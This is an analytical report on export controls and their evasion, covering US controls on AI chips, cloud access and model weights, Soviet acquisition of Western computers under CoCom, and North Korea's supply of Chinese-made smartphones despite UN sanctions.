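# How Restricted States Obtain Controlled Digital Technology, and What It Implies for Controls on AI Chips, Cloud Access and Model Weights

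## What is controlled, and how to measure a leak

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, or to send them to a named user or for a named use. Both these laws and attempts to evade them are old. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) recounts how prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to evade Britain's 1749 and 1782 bans on exporting textile machinery so that they could build up manufacturing at home. The United States set up its first comprehensive peacetime system of export controls in 1949, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Since October 2022 it has used such controls to restrict sales to China of AI chips, the processors built for training and running large AI models.

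A restricted state, meaning a country cut off from some technology by embargoes, sanctions or export controls, usually gets some of that technology anyway. North Koreans use smartphones, and Western servers still reach Russia. How much controls on AI can achieve despite such leaks depends largely on the quantity the buyer needs. Smuggling two hundred laptops for a ministry is far easier than smuggling a hundred thousand chips for a laboratory that wants them all in one building, so a control that fails to stop the ministry can still stop the laboratory.

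### How an export control works

American law matters most because American firms design most of the world's leading AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. An exporter must establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number, a description and a reason for control.

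The control list describes AI chips by speed, and the legal measure is total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The list's main entry starts at 4,800, according to the Compute Law Blog, so it also covers Nvidia's H200 and B200 and AMD's MI300X.

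The same arithmetic gives a unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which measures computing power as the number of H100s that would supply it. A B200 is about 2.3 H100e. Nvidia's H20, a cut-down chip for Chinese buyers, is only 0.15 H100e, but that figure understates its usefulness for running trained models. The H20 kept its high-bandwidth memory, a stack of fast memory beside the processor, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is answering users.

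Because the control thresholds are published, chip designers can build products that stay just below them. After the first controls of 2022, Nvidia slowed the links between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. BIS closed that gap in 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the new thresholds. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) treats such chips as a workaround, which is fair, but their sale was lawful, so a count of the chips China obtained should include them and a count of smuggled chips should not.

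Controls also depend on destination. A chip that may go to Japan without a licence needs one for China, which belongs to a group of countries under an American arms embargo. BIS restricts end users by name, through its Entity List of firms and institutions to which exporters may not ship controlled items without permission. A business may no longer be covered once a listed firm sells it. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sold its Honor business in November 2020, BIS never listed the new owner's firm, and Honor went back to dealing with American suppliers. Controls on end use can cover goods that appear on no list, for example if they are bound for a weapons programme.

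An exporter that needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application. Written policy sets the starting point, which may be a "presumption of denial" that the applicant must overcome or a case-by-case review with no default answer. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The conditions limit a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and require the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

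Taiwanese plants make most advanced AI chips, so controls that covered only goods made in America would achieve little. American rules therefore reach abroad. They cover American goods anywhere in the world and anything that passes through the United States. Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items* explains that they also cover foreign goods with more than a "de minimis" share of controlled American content. The regulations set that share by value, according to CISA's *De minimis Regulation*. The foreign direct product rule goes further. It can cover an item with no American parts if a foreign plant made it with American technology, software or equipment. BIS extended the rule in 2020 to any firm making chips for Huawei, and in 2024 to more chips and chipmaking machines. The rule has force because hardly any advanced chip plant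 can do without American tools. This makes the supply of those tools a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that their refusal to sell stops the steps that follow.

### Why the grip loosens after the first sale

Legally, export controls still apply after the first sale. A buyer in Singapore needs a licence to send a listed chip on to China, and may need one to transfer it to another company in Singapore. But the government's control is strongest at the first sale, where a known exporter with assets at home must get permission before shipping. Later sales happen between foreign companies, out of the government's sight. One of them may be a front company, which buys in its own name while hiding the real customer. Most diversion, the movement of goods sold for a permitted buyer or country to a forbidden one, happens at this stage.

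The seller's liability is also limited, because many of the rules apply only where a firm has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The Congressional Research Service counts that standard among the gaps in the system, along with BIS's difficulty inspecting licensed users inside China. BIS's May 2025 guidance on diversion gave companies a list of "red flags" to watch for and, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, relied on the industry to monitor itself.

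Punishment can come years after a violation. BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in 2015. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, sold to the university until 2021. In July 2025, the company pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million in penalties.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that chip controls depend on three abilities they do not themselves provide: checking who is using a chip after its sale, detecting its passage through third countries, and stopping the same customer from renting equivalent computing elsewhere. That is a little too strong, since a licence can require reporting, although the reports come from the party under suspicion.

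### Chips, remote use and model weights

Controls on AI try to restrict the hardware, remote access to it, and the models trained on it. *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, by the law firm Steptoe, calls these three the "AI access triad".

Chips are the easiest to control because they are physical objects from a handful of plants, and large collections of them draw a lot of power. Smuggling one chip also gives the recipient only one, because chips can't readily be copied. Ansari repeats the usual case for governing AI through computing power, which is that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that data and algorithms are not.

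A company in a restricted state can use a controlled chip without importing it, by renting time on a machine in another country and sending its work over the network. For years this was lawful even where buying the same chip was forbidden, because BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity as a service is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS narrowed that position in November 2026 by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres that supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100e. Renting does have one advantage for the controlling side, because the operator can cut the customer off, which nobody can do once the chips themselves are in China.

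Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. One leaked copy is enough and nobody can recall it, so the percentage of copies leaked is not a meaningful measure. Open-weight models cannot leak, because anyone may already download them. The United States has adopted only one export control on weights, as part of a rule that officials never enforced.

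### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued that rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in its last days in January 2025. It was the only attempt so far to manage all three in one worldwide system. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) described it as balancing control over advanced technology, promotion of American products and leverage for deals with individual countries.

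The rule required a licence to sell listed chips to any buyer in any country, then relaxed that requirement for more trusted countries. Chips could go almost freely to the top tier, which was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Britain and Germany. China, Russia and North Korea were in the bottom tier, where licence applications faced a presumption of denial. Most of the world fell in between, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the limits for these countries in advanced GPUs, the usual type of AI chip. Ordinary buyers in a middle-tier country could together import 50,000, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement with Washington. A company that met American security standards could apply for its own allowance of up to 320,000 over two years. Orders of up to about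 1,700 needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap. The rule also restricted transfers of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not of open-weight models.

The caps were partly a response to the problem of resale. If inspectors cannot follow chips after the first sale, a cap on how many enter a country at least limits how many can leave it. The allowance for small orders weakened the caps, because sixty front companies with 1,700 chips each would together hold more than 100,000.

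Critics argued mainly that the rule would hurt American business and diplomacy, as in Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, a decision by the GAO, Congress's audit office, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the rule was still legally in effect, though officials were acting as if it were gone. The Commerce Department drafted another worldwide permit system but withdrew it in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the original rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which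 uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" under an executive order on terminology. The new rule removed the entry for model weights and added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out.

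Sources disagree about what happened in the eighteen months between. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that sales of high-end chips to Chinese subsidiaries outside China need a licence, and that firms could keep using chips they already had. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of the department, takes this as a sign that American firms had been making illicit sales. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during this period which parts of the old rule still applied. The figures depend on which reading is used, because the same chips could count as either smuggled goods or legal supply.

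### Six measures of a leak

American regulations already contain a test, called "foreign availability", for when a control has stopped working. As quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it requires that a comparable item be available from a non-American source "in sufficient quantities" to make the control ineffective. The test covers both quality and quantity, so a few working examples in a restricted state are not enough to meet it. Six measures apply the same idea to smuggling and make it possible to compare Soviet computers with AI servers.

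The leak share is the part of a restricted state's total supply of an item that arrived in breach of the controls:

*leak share = smuggled ÷ (smuggled + legal + home-made)*

Total supply should include domestically made chips because they can be a large part of it. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese products will make up 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026. If that is right, the leak share by value could not exceed half, even if every foreign chip were smuggled. The leak share can also rise while a country's total supply falls. Suppose a country buys 90 chips legally and smuggles 10, a leak share of 10 percent. A ban then ends the legal sales, smuggling doubles to 20, and local factories start to make 20. The leak share is now 50 percent, but the country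 gets 40 chips instead of 100. The leaked share of a restricted state's supply also differs from the leaked share of the maker's output. Even if only 1 percent of a maker's chips are diverted, they may be most of what a restricted state has.

The price premium is how much more a restricted buyer pays than a permitted one. A high premium means that the control is making the goods harder to get, but a low one can mean either that goods move freely or that few people want them.

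Delay is the time between an item's first sale to permitted buyers and its arrival in the restricted state. The generation gap is the number of product generations between the best item the state has in useful numbers and the best on open sale. A five-year delay may equal one generation for a machine tool and several for an AI chip.

"Largest scale reached" means the most units the state has made work together in one system. "Access to repair and updates" covers spare parts, software fixes and the maker's help. This access matters more for a cluster of many thousands of chips, where some fail every day and must be replaced, than for a phone, which still makes calls for years without updates.

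An invented example shows how far these can diverge. A country wants 300 foreign phones for its officials and a cluster of 100,000 AI chips to train a large model. Nobody sells to it legally. Smugglers bring in all 300 phones, along with 6,000 chips in small lots for many buyers. Local factories make another 14,000 chips. All chip counts are in H100e.

| Measure | Phones | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
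| Leak share | 100% | 30% |
| Price premium | 40% | 50% |
| Delay | 3 months | 3 months |
| Generation gap | None | None |
| Largest scale reached | 300 separate phones, all it wanted | 800 chips in one cluster, of 100,000 wanted |
| Repair and updates | No help from the maker, little harm | No help from the maker, growing losses |

The phone control has failed on every measure that matters to the officials. The chip control looks just as bad on delay and generation gap. But a training run that uses 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, would take about 31 years on the country's largest cluster. It would take four years if the government seized all 6,000 smuggled chips and put them in one hall, and 15 months if it also added every domestically made chip, on the generous assumption that chips of different makes work together without loss.

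The 800 chips could still run an already trained model for the country's ministries or army from the day they were plugged in. They therefore leave intact a control meant to keep the country from training the largest models, but defeat one meant to keep its army from using AI.

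## Soviet bloc computers under the CoCom embargo

From 1949 to 1994, Western governments ran a joint embargo on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. By 1985 its members were the United States, Canada, Japan and twelve European countries, including Turkey. They agreed by informal consensus on lists of arms, nuclear materials and "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Each government then policed its own exporters, some much more strictly than others.

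The dual-use list covered computers above a certain power, and members had to seek an exception to sell them. In late 1973, during détente, President Nixon ordered a review of which computers the United States could prudently sell. Gus Weiss recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that he led the review. The reviewers reasoned that Moscow was short of foreign currency and would spend what it had on the most powerful machines available, which were also the best suited to nuclear weapons design and code work. They expected sales to bring in little money at high risk. In March 1974 Nixon moderately raised the power limit, restricted the sale of manufacturing technology and banned exports of the largest computers.

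Western technology in the bloc did not always mean that the embargo had been breached, because a good deal of trade stayed legal. The Soviet Union owned some lawfully exported IBM computers, and Hungary and Poland built French and British designs, respectively, under licence. Until 1980 Soviet buyers could also import electronics-grade silicon without restriction, and they bought hundreds of tons of it.

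### Shopping lists, traders and the Farewell papers

The fullest public account of Soviet collection of Western technology is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). It names no author, but the CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, sent out a copy with a letter saying that the recipient might find the graphics and style "familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

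The Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK, which brought together the heads of the main arms-making ministries, coordinated the system. Design bureaus in twelve industries sent it requests for particular Western documents or samples. The commission listed the requests it approved, set aside money for them and divided the work among the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU), the East European services and organisations that collected openly, such as the Academy of Sciences. In one entry from the mid-1970s, it asked the KGB for technical documents on IBM's System/370 computers. The fund for these requests came to about half a billion roubles a year, which the American analysts put at $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power.

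Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors brought back more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents. About half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents were used to improve weapons and military equipment. About 90 percent of the documents collected each year were unclassified. Soviet managers credited documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar with saving five years of development. The American analysts acknowledged that the managers tended to inflate such savings. The time it took to field a new weapon stayed about the same.

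The collectors wholly or partly met only about a third of the VPK's requests each year. The Office of the Secretary of Defense took this as a sign that Western security and export controls had some effect. It found the growth in requests, about 15 percent a year, less reassuring.

A separate programme, under the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services, bought production equipment in quantity. It relied heavily on independent Western traders, who arranged the purchase and shipping for a fee or commission. American analysts identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversions.

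Until 1981 American officials had only scattered evidence of this. That year French intelligence began receiving papers from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated stolen technology. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July. Vetrov, whom the French called "Farewell", photographed 4,000 KGB documents, which named more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB branch that collected technology abroad. Weiss writes that Line X had met between two thirds and three quarters of its requests, far above the Pentagon's one third. The two figures may not conflict, because Weiss's figure covers a single service and may be a running total from 1970.

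Western governments used the papers to expel or expose about 200 intelligence officers and their sources, and Line X's work in Europe collapsed. Weiss also proposed feeding the KGB doctored versions of the products it was seeking. He says that altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and that flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline. He rates the scheme a great success, but it was his own idea. Even so, it points to a weakness of buying through spies and smugglers, since the buyer cannot ask the manufacturer whether the goods are sound.

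### Copying the IBM System/360

By the mid-1960s, Soviet computers had unreliable components and too little memory for economic work, and the country's many models could not run each other's programs. Soviet planners decided to build a single family of compatible machines modeled on IBM's System/360, which was already a commercial success and had a large stock of programs. The Soviet family was called the ES EVM, or "Unified System", and was also known as Ryad ("series"). *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) calls the result "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's machines.

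The date of this decision is unclear. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalls that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences leaked it about ten years earlier. The official history dates it to an agreement among six bloc countries in December 1969. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, the leading Soviet institute on the project had written favourably about the System/360 in 1966. Levin recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that the first three models already had names by the middle of 1968.

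The Soviet Union and East Germany both secretly acquired IBM computers to study, but they copied them in different ways, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). Soviet engineers mainly adopted the architecture (how the computer organises its processors, memory and instructions) and built it from their own components. The East Germans also tried to reproduce the physical layout. They dismantled the machine, measured and analysed its parts and circuits, and needed at least 7,000 man-years to reach a production prototype. Their ES-1040 was the best of the first-generation RYAD computers and could run IBM's operating system unmodified.

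The Soviet machines had more problems, which the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) explains component by component. IBM's microcode, the machine's lowest-level program, depended on circuits running at particular speeds. Soviet circuits ran at different speeds, so Soviet engineers had to write their own microcode. Adapting IBM's operating systems took them about as long as IBM had taken to write them. IBM documents, both openly available and proprietary, helped the engineers more than the stolen hardware did.

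Western technical documents could also mislead Soviet designers. The designers of the large ES-1050 used twelve-layer circuit boards when Western technical literature was full of praise for multilayer boards. American engineers had meanwhile found that each extra layer led to more faulty boards, and they typically used no more than four layers for that kind of circuit. The CIA's analysts suspected that the Soviet designers were unaware of this change in American practice. Some ES-1050s barely worked, or did not work at all, for long periods after installation.

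IBM brought out the System/360 in 1964 and 1965. The Soviet bloc began serial production of the two smallest models of its copy, the ES EVM, in late 1972, about three years behind the Soviet schedule. In 1971 a Soviet planning official had hinted that 12,000 to 15,000 machines would be available during the five-year plan ending in 1975, but Soviet and East European factories built only about 1,700 in that period. They made a little more than 15,000 over the whole life of the ES EVM, which lasted into the 1990s.

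The main shortage was of integrated circuits, and the armed forces had first pick of the good ones. Factory workers wired panels by hand where Western producers used machines. The finished computers had about a quarter of the memory their designers had planned, and users complained of overheating and broken disk drives. If the CIA's figure of "150 to 200 percent more" is right, the computers also needed two and a half to three times as many people to run them as Western computers did.

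### Richard Müller's VAX computers

Richard Müller, a West German businessman, was the best known of the independent traders. He began supplying the Soviet bloc in the early 1970s and at one time had more than 75 firms in Austria, France, Switzerland, Britain, the United States and West Germany. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

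The American government put him on a list of forbidden customers in 1981. Time reported that between then and 1983, a firm he controlled still bought two VAX 11/780 computers from the West German subsidiary of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the American company that made them. Both computers went missing. Today's Entity List has the same weakness, because banning a named buyer does little if he can buy under another name.

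In late 1983 Müller tried to send seven large VAX machines to the Soviet Union. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany had bought them in the United States. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

The VAX was a powerful minicomputer that Soviet buyers wanted for designing chips. DEC introduced the first model in October 1977. In early 1985, CIA analysts expected the first Soviet machine of its class by the end of that year. Each VAX that got past the embargo could therefore give a design office a machine that Soviet industry did not yet make. Seven VAXes would have helped a few such offices considerably, but would hardly have changed the supply of computers in a country that already had more than 25,000 computers in 1976.

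### Chipmaking machines and chips

The larger leak was in chip-making equipment. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces, both controlled and uncontrolled. In one year of the early 1970s, its illegal purchases included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 diffusion furnaces, which add impurities to silicon to give it the right electrical properties. The Office of the Secretary of Defense judged that this equipment was largely why the Western lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985.

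Finished chips also came in through trading companies, perhaps as many as 100 million a year. Soviet engineers used Western chips as models for their own. They based the KR580IK80A microprocessor on Intel's 8080A and kept part of its number in the name.

Making such chips cheaply and in large numbers was harder. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) notes that many Soviet designs split a processor across several chips, a sign that factories struggled to make more complex single-chip processors. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA's analysts suspected that Soviet output was between a thousandth and a hundredth of that, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000. Low output also held down yield, the share of chips that work. American manufacturers credited much of their high yield to volume, which helped them quickly find the steps that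 were ruining chips. A Soviet factory with the same machines but a small production run took longer to find them.

East Germany made the bloc's best-known attempt to catch up in memory chips. It put billions of marks into microelectronics, and in September 1988 the state firm Carl Zeiss Jena presented Erich Honecker, the country's leader, with samples of a one-megabit chip. Japanese companies had begun mass-producing such chips only about two years earlier, but East German factories had made no more than small batches by the time the state collapsed.

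For some purposes, a few machines were enough. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk of Norway broke CoCom rules by selling the Soviet Union a handful of computer-controlled milling machines for ship propellers. American officials blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines quieter and so harder to track, although how much the machines contributed is disputed. A navy needs only a few propellers a year, and one good machine can cut many. A purchase that small could not have supplied computers to the Soviet Union's roughly 50,000 industrial enterprises.

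### How far behind

The CIA's 1985 estimates compare the dates on which American and Soviet makers first delivered equivalent products.

| Product | American lead |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes (ES EVM) | 7–8 years |
| Magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |

Comparing first deliveries understates the Soviet lag, because a country can deliver one machine years before it can supply everyone who wants one. For mainframes, the CIA added about four years to account for quantity, quality and value for money, which brings the lag to 11 or 12 years. The gap in numbers was just as wide for minicomputers. Soviet officials hoped to be making 1,000 machines of their main series a year by 1982, but almost 100,000 DEC machines of the type the Soviets were copying were already in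 use worldwide by the end of 1981.

The leak share was small for whole computers, since the bloc made most of its own, but probably much larger for chipmaking equipment. The price premium seems to have been bearable. The Pentagon said the Soviets paid their traders "lucrative, but not outrageous prices". The Soviets did badly on scale. The Cray-1, the first American commercial supercomputer, reached a customer in 1976, and the Soviet Union still had nothing in its class in early 1985. Line X never obtained the designs for such a machine.

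Repairs also remained a weakness. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet computer device siezed on return to US* describes a $70,000 image-processing system, built for studying aerial and satellite photographs, that had reached the Soviet Union illegally through Britain. Its owners sent it back to the American manufacturer for an upgrade, and federal agents seized it in California.

These shortages hurt civilians far more than the armed forces. The CIA judged that the Soviets had enough computers for high-priority military and civilian projects that needed few machines, but that everyone else faced delays. The embargo, which was aimed at military strength, therefore partly succeeded, but it also hurt factories and offices that were not its main target.

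### The embargo, the plan or the copying

In 1985, CIA analysts listed nine causes of the lag, and the embargo was not among them. They blamed central planning, under which a factory could not easily get new parts when a design changed. Managers earned far more by meeting quotas, even with faulty goods, than by taking risks with new products. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already done. Some officials also feared that computers would weaken the state's control over information. Goodman, in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, also emphasises that Soviet institutions and investment decisions in computing had long differed from Western ones, and says that the leadership began to reassess the value of computing only in the late 1950s.

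A memory factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, is good evidence for this view. A Japanese company built it under contract, supplied extensive documentation and handed it over in working order in December 1976. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of capacity. The CIA's source blamed poor Soviet metals. The embargo had not kept the factory from getting the technology it needed, though that technology was already becoming obsolete, and the Japanese company itself stopped making that kind of memory in 1976.

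Central planning alone cannot explain how badly the Soviet models turned out, because East Germany also had central planning and built a better copy of the IBM machine. The CIA attributed East Germany's success to close cooperation with West German manufacturers. If that is right, engineers in a planned economy did better where the embargo was easier to get around, which suggests that the embargo was holding the others back.

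The diverted chipmaking machines support the same conclusion. If access to Western equipment really did halve the gap in microelectronics, lack of access had been a large part of the problem. The Pentagon wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to stress this. But the CIA, which was much more pessimistic about Soviet prospects, also thought that complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West could narrow a particular gap, "at least temporarily".

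The case that the embargo worked is probably strongest for the largest computers. Weiss credits the 1974 ban with closing off Western help, and the Soviet Union had a motive to buy. But his own review had found that the country could not afford many imports. Without the embargo, it would most likely have bought a few powerful machines for its weapons laboratories and kept making mediocre ones for everyone else.

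Copying also caused delay. A copyist must wait for the original to exist, then obtain it, understand it, adapt it to local parts and set up production, while the original's makers work on its successor. The first and second generations of the ES EVM were each seven to eight years late. In 1980 the CIA judged that bloc countries had committed themselves to keeping their future machines compatible with IBM's, and it expected the delay to grow. It forecast that in the late 1980s they would be using computers comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s. Roald Sagdeev, Gorbachev's former science adviser, wrote in 1994 that the Soviets had trailed Western standards in computers and microelectronics by 15 years.

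Soviet engineers who did not copy IBM fared no better. The designers of the Elbrus, the country's main hope for a supercomputer, did not have to wait for an original to copy, but they depended on the same factories as the engineers who did. The Elbrus could in theory combine ten processors. Factories built between five and ten a year from 1979, and a source who knew of the deliveries told the CIA that all but one had a single processor. The improved Elbrus-2, which Soviet engineers had mentioned as early as 1977, was still not in production in September 1983.

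## Phones, software and processors in North Korea

Unlike the Soviet bloc, which made most of its own computers, North Korea makes few if any of its own phones. It has about one mobile subscription for every four people, despite being under one of the broadest trade bans in the world.

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2397* on December 22, 2017, weeks after a North Korean missile launch. It requires all member states to prevent the direct or indirect supply to North Korea of "all industrial machinery (HS codes 84 and 85)". HS codes are customs categories that most of the world uses. Category 84 includes computers, and 85 includes phones, network equipment and chips, so the ban covers much more than the phrase "industrial machinery" suggests. The only exception is for parts that keep civilian airliners safe. Unlike the American rules for AI chips, the ban has no speed threshold,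 so supplying a cheap phone is as illegal as supplying a server.

American sanctions are "even more stringent" than the UN's, according to Rathbone and Jeydel's *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, & 2375*. An exporter needs a licence to send North Korea almost anything American except food and medicine. Foreign companies have paid large penalties for ignoring such rules. The Chinese equipment maker ZTE, for example, agreed in 2018 to pay $1 billion over shipments to Iran and North Korea.

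After the UN ban, new phone models kept appearing in North Korean shops even though official imports from China stopped. *How a sanctions-busting smartphone business thrives in North Korea* (2019), a Reuters investigation published by The Express Tribune, found that North Korea officially imported $82 million of mobile phones from China in 2017 and none in 2018.

### How a phone reaches a North Korean buyer

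38 North's *The Big Expansion of North Korea's Cellular Sector*, which presents a 2026 survey by a Washington research group, counts at least 24 domestic smartphone brands. Every handset in the survey appears to have come from a Chinese manufacturer. The manufacturer typically puts a North Korean brand name on a model it already makes and ships it to a trading company in North Korea, which installs a local version of Android. Some of these trading companies have little to do with electronics. Madusan, which sells at least six models, also lists real estate, fishing and precious metals among its business areas.

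The best-documented phone is the Pyongyang 2423, which went on sale in late 2018, about a year into the ban. According to North Korean propaganda, a local joint venture, Checom, made it. North Korea Tech's *The origins of the Pyongyang 2423 smartphone* (2019) compared it with the Soda S1, a phone from the Shenzhen firm Chenyee. The two had the same processor, screen, cameras and battery, and their published dimensions matched to a tenth of a millimetre. Only the memory differed, with two gigabytes in the North Korean version and three in the original.

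Reuters examined a 2423 and traced its identification number to Gionee, the Chinese company whose assets had gone into Chenyee. The phone had a processor from Taiwan's MediaTek and a memory card from Japan's Toshiba. Daily NK, a Seoul news outlet with anonymous sources inside North Korea, looked up the identification number of the next model, the 2425, and also traced it to Gionee. No phone in Gionee's range looked like the 2425, so the company may have made it to order.

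MediaTek and Toshiba both said that they had no business with North Korea. That may well have been true, since their parts had probably passed through a phone factory and at least one trader before reaching the country. Even so, the 2423 came out only about six months after the Soda S1, whereas the Soviet bloc's copies of IBM mainframes appeared seven or eight years after the originals.

One recent model seems to come from India. 38 North's *North Korea Taps India for Smartphones* matches the Phurunhanal 9-3, on sale since the summer of 2025, to the Agni 3 from Lava International. The two phones look identical and have the same processor. No one had previously linked a phone on sale in North Korea to a maker outside China. The match does not show whether Lava itself sold the phones to North Korea or knew where they were going. Phurunhanal does not manufacture phones, although it owns what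 look like some of the country's most advanced electronics production lines.

Some suppliers do not hide their dealings with North Korea. At a German trade fair in 2024, the Chinese phone maker Doogee promoted the flip phone it had made for Madusan, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Fold and Flip Phones for the Wealthy*. China says it upholds the UN sanctions, but it also defends what it calls "normal trade" with North Korea. A ban that depends on every country policing its own exporters will not stop much if the main supplier's government ignores violations.

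Accounts differ on whether North Korea assembles any phones itself. A single anonymous source told Daily NK that factories there build them from parts bought through Chinese companies, but 38 North sees no sign of this. The dispute makes little difference for judging the ban, because the parts are just as illegal as the phones.

North Korea's government disrupted the phone trade more than the United Nations did. According to 38 North's *North Korea's Smartphone Market Expands as Border Restrictions End*, it shut the border to all but essential imports in early 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and state media then reported no new phones for several years. New brands and models appeared once the border reopened in 2023. Border controls could evidently stop phone imports, but nobody had used them to do so between 2017 and the pandemic.

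Prices are harder to interpret. In 2019 basic phones cost between $100 and $400, when people earned about $100 a month on average. One young woman told Reuters that in 2013 she had sold two pigs and smuggled herbs from China to raise $183 for a phone, which she then used to run a business selling Chinese clothes and shampoo. At the top of the market, Madusan offers a folding phone for what is almost certainly $2,000. It appears to be an Honor Magic V2 RSR, which costs about the same elsewhere. That suggests a small price premium, though the comparison covers only one phone.

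Part of the excess North Koreans pay for phones is unrelated to sanctions. A former student who reached South Korea in 2017 described the official shops to Williams and Schiess for *Project Reveal*, their study of North Korean phone software. He said that buying a phone there took about three months and required stamps from the police and the security agency. Of every 100 phones that arrived, he said, the shop sold 70 or 80 to brokers, who resold them in the markets at inflated prices.

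### Subscribers and networks

The usual figure for the size of the market is 6.35 million mobile subscriptions, which the International Telecommunication Union got from the North Korean government. The figure almost certainly dates from the end of 2022, as 38 North's *A Visual Look at Smartphone Penetration in North Korea* and Arab News' *Pyongyang calling* (2026) both state, although 38 North's 2026 survey dates it to 2024. The World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* also stops in 2022, at 24.1 subscriptions per 100 people, which gives about the same total for a population of about 26 million.

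Only estimates are available for later years. The industry research firm GSMA Intelligence put the number of connections at 7.51 million at the start of 2024, according to the trade blog Operator Watch (2024), and at 7.85 million at the end of 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. These figures are for connections rather than people and include basic phones as well as smartphones.

Much of the network dates from before the 2017 ban. Orascom, an Egyptian company, launched the 3G service Koryolink in December 2008, and a state-owned competitor, Kangsong, followed in 2013. Huawei supplied 3G equipment after Kim Jong Il, then North Korea's leader, toured the company in 2006. The Washington Post reported in 2019, based on leaked documents, that Huawei had worked on North Korean projects for years with Panda International, a Chinese state-owned firm. Such sales could still have broken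 American rules if the equipment had enough American content, and the Commerce Department was looking into whether they had.

North Korea's 4G service began in October 2023, almost 14 years after the first commercial 4G networks opened in Scandinavia. North Koreans could buy a phone six months after the equivalent foreign model went on sale, but they waited more than a decade for 4G. Sanctions could plausibly slow a network more than a phone, because a phone works by itself while a network needs thousands of compatible parts and engineers to install them. 38 North suspects that the border closure also delayed the upgrade by several years, and the government may not have wanted to upgrade quickly because it fears outside information.

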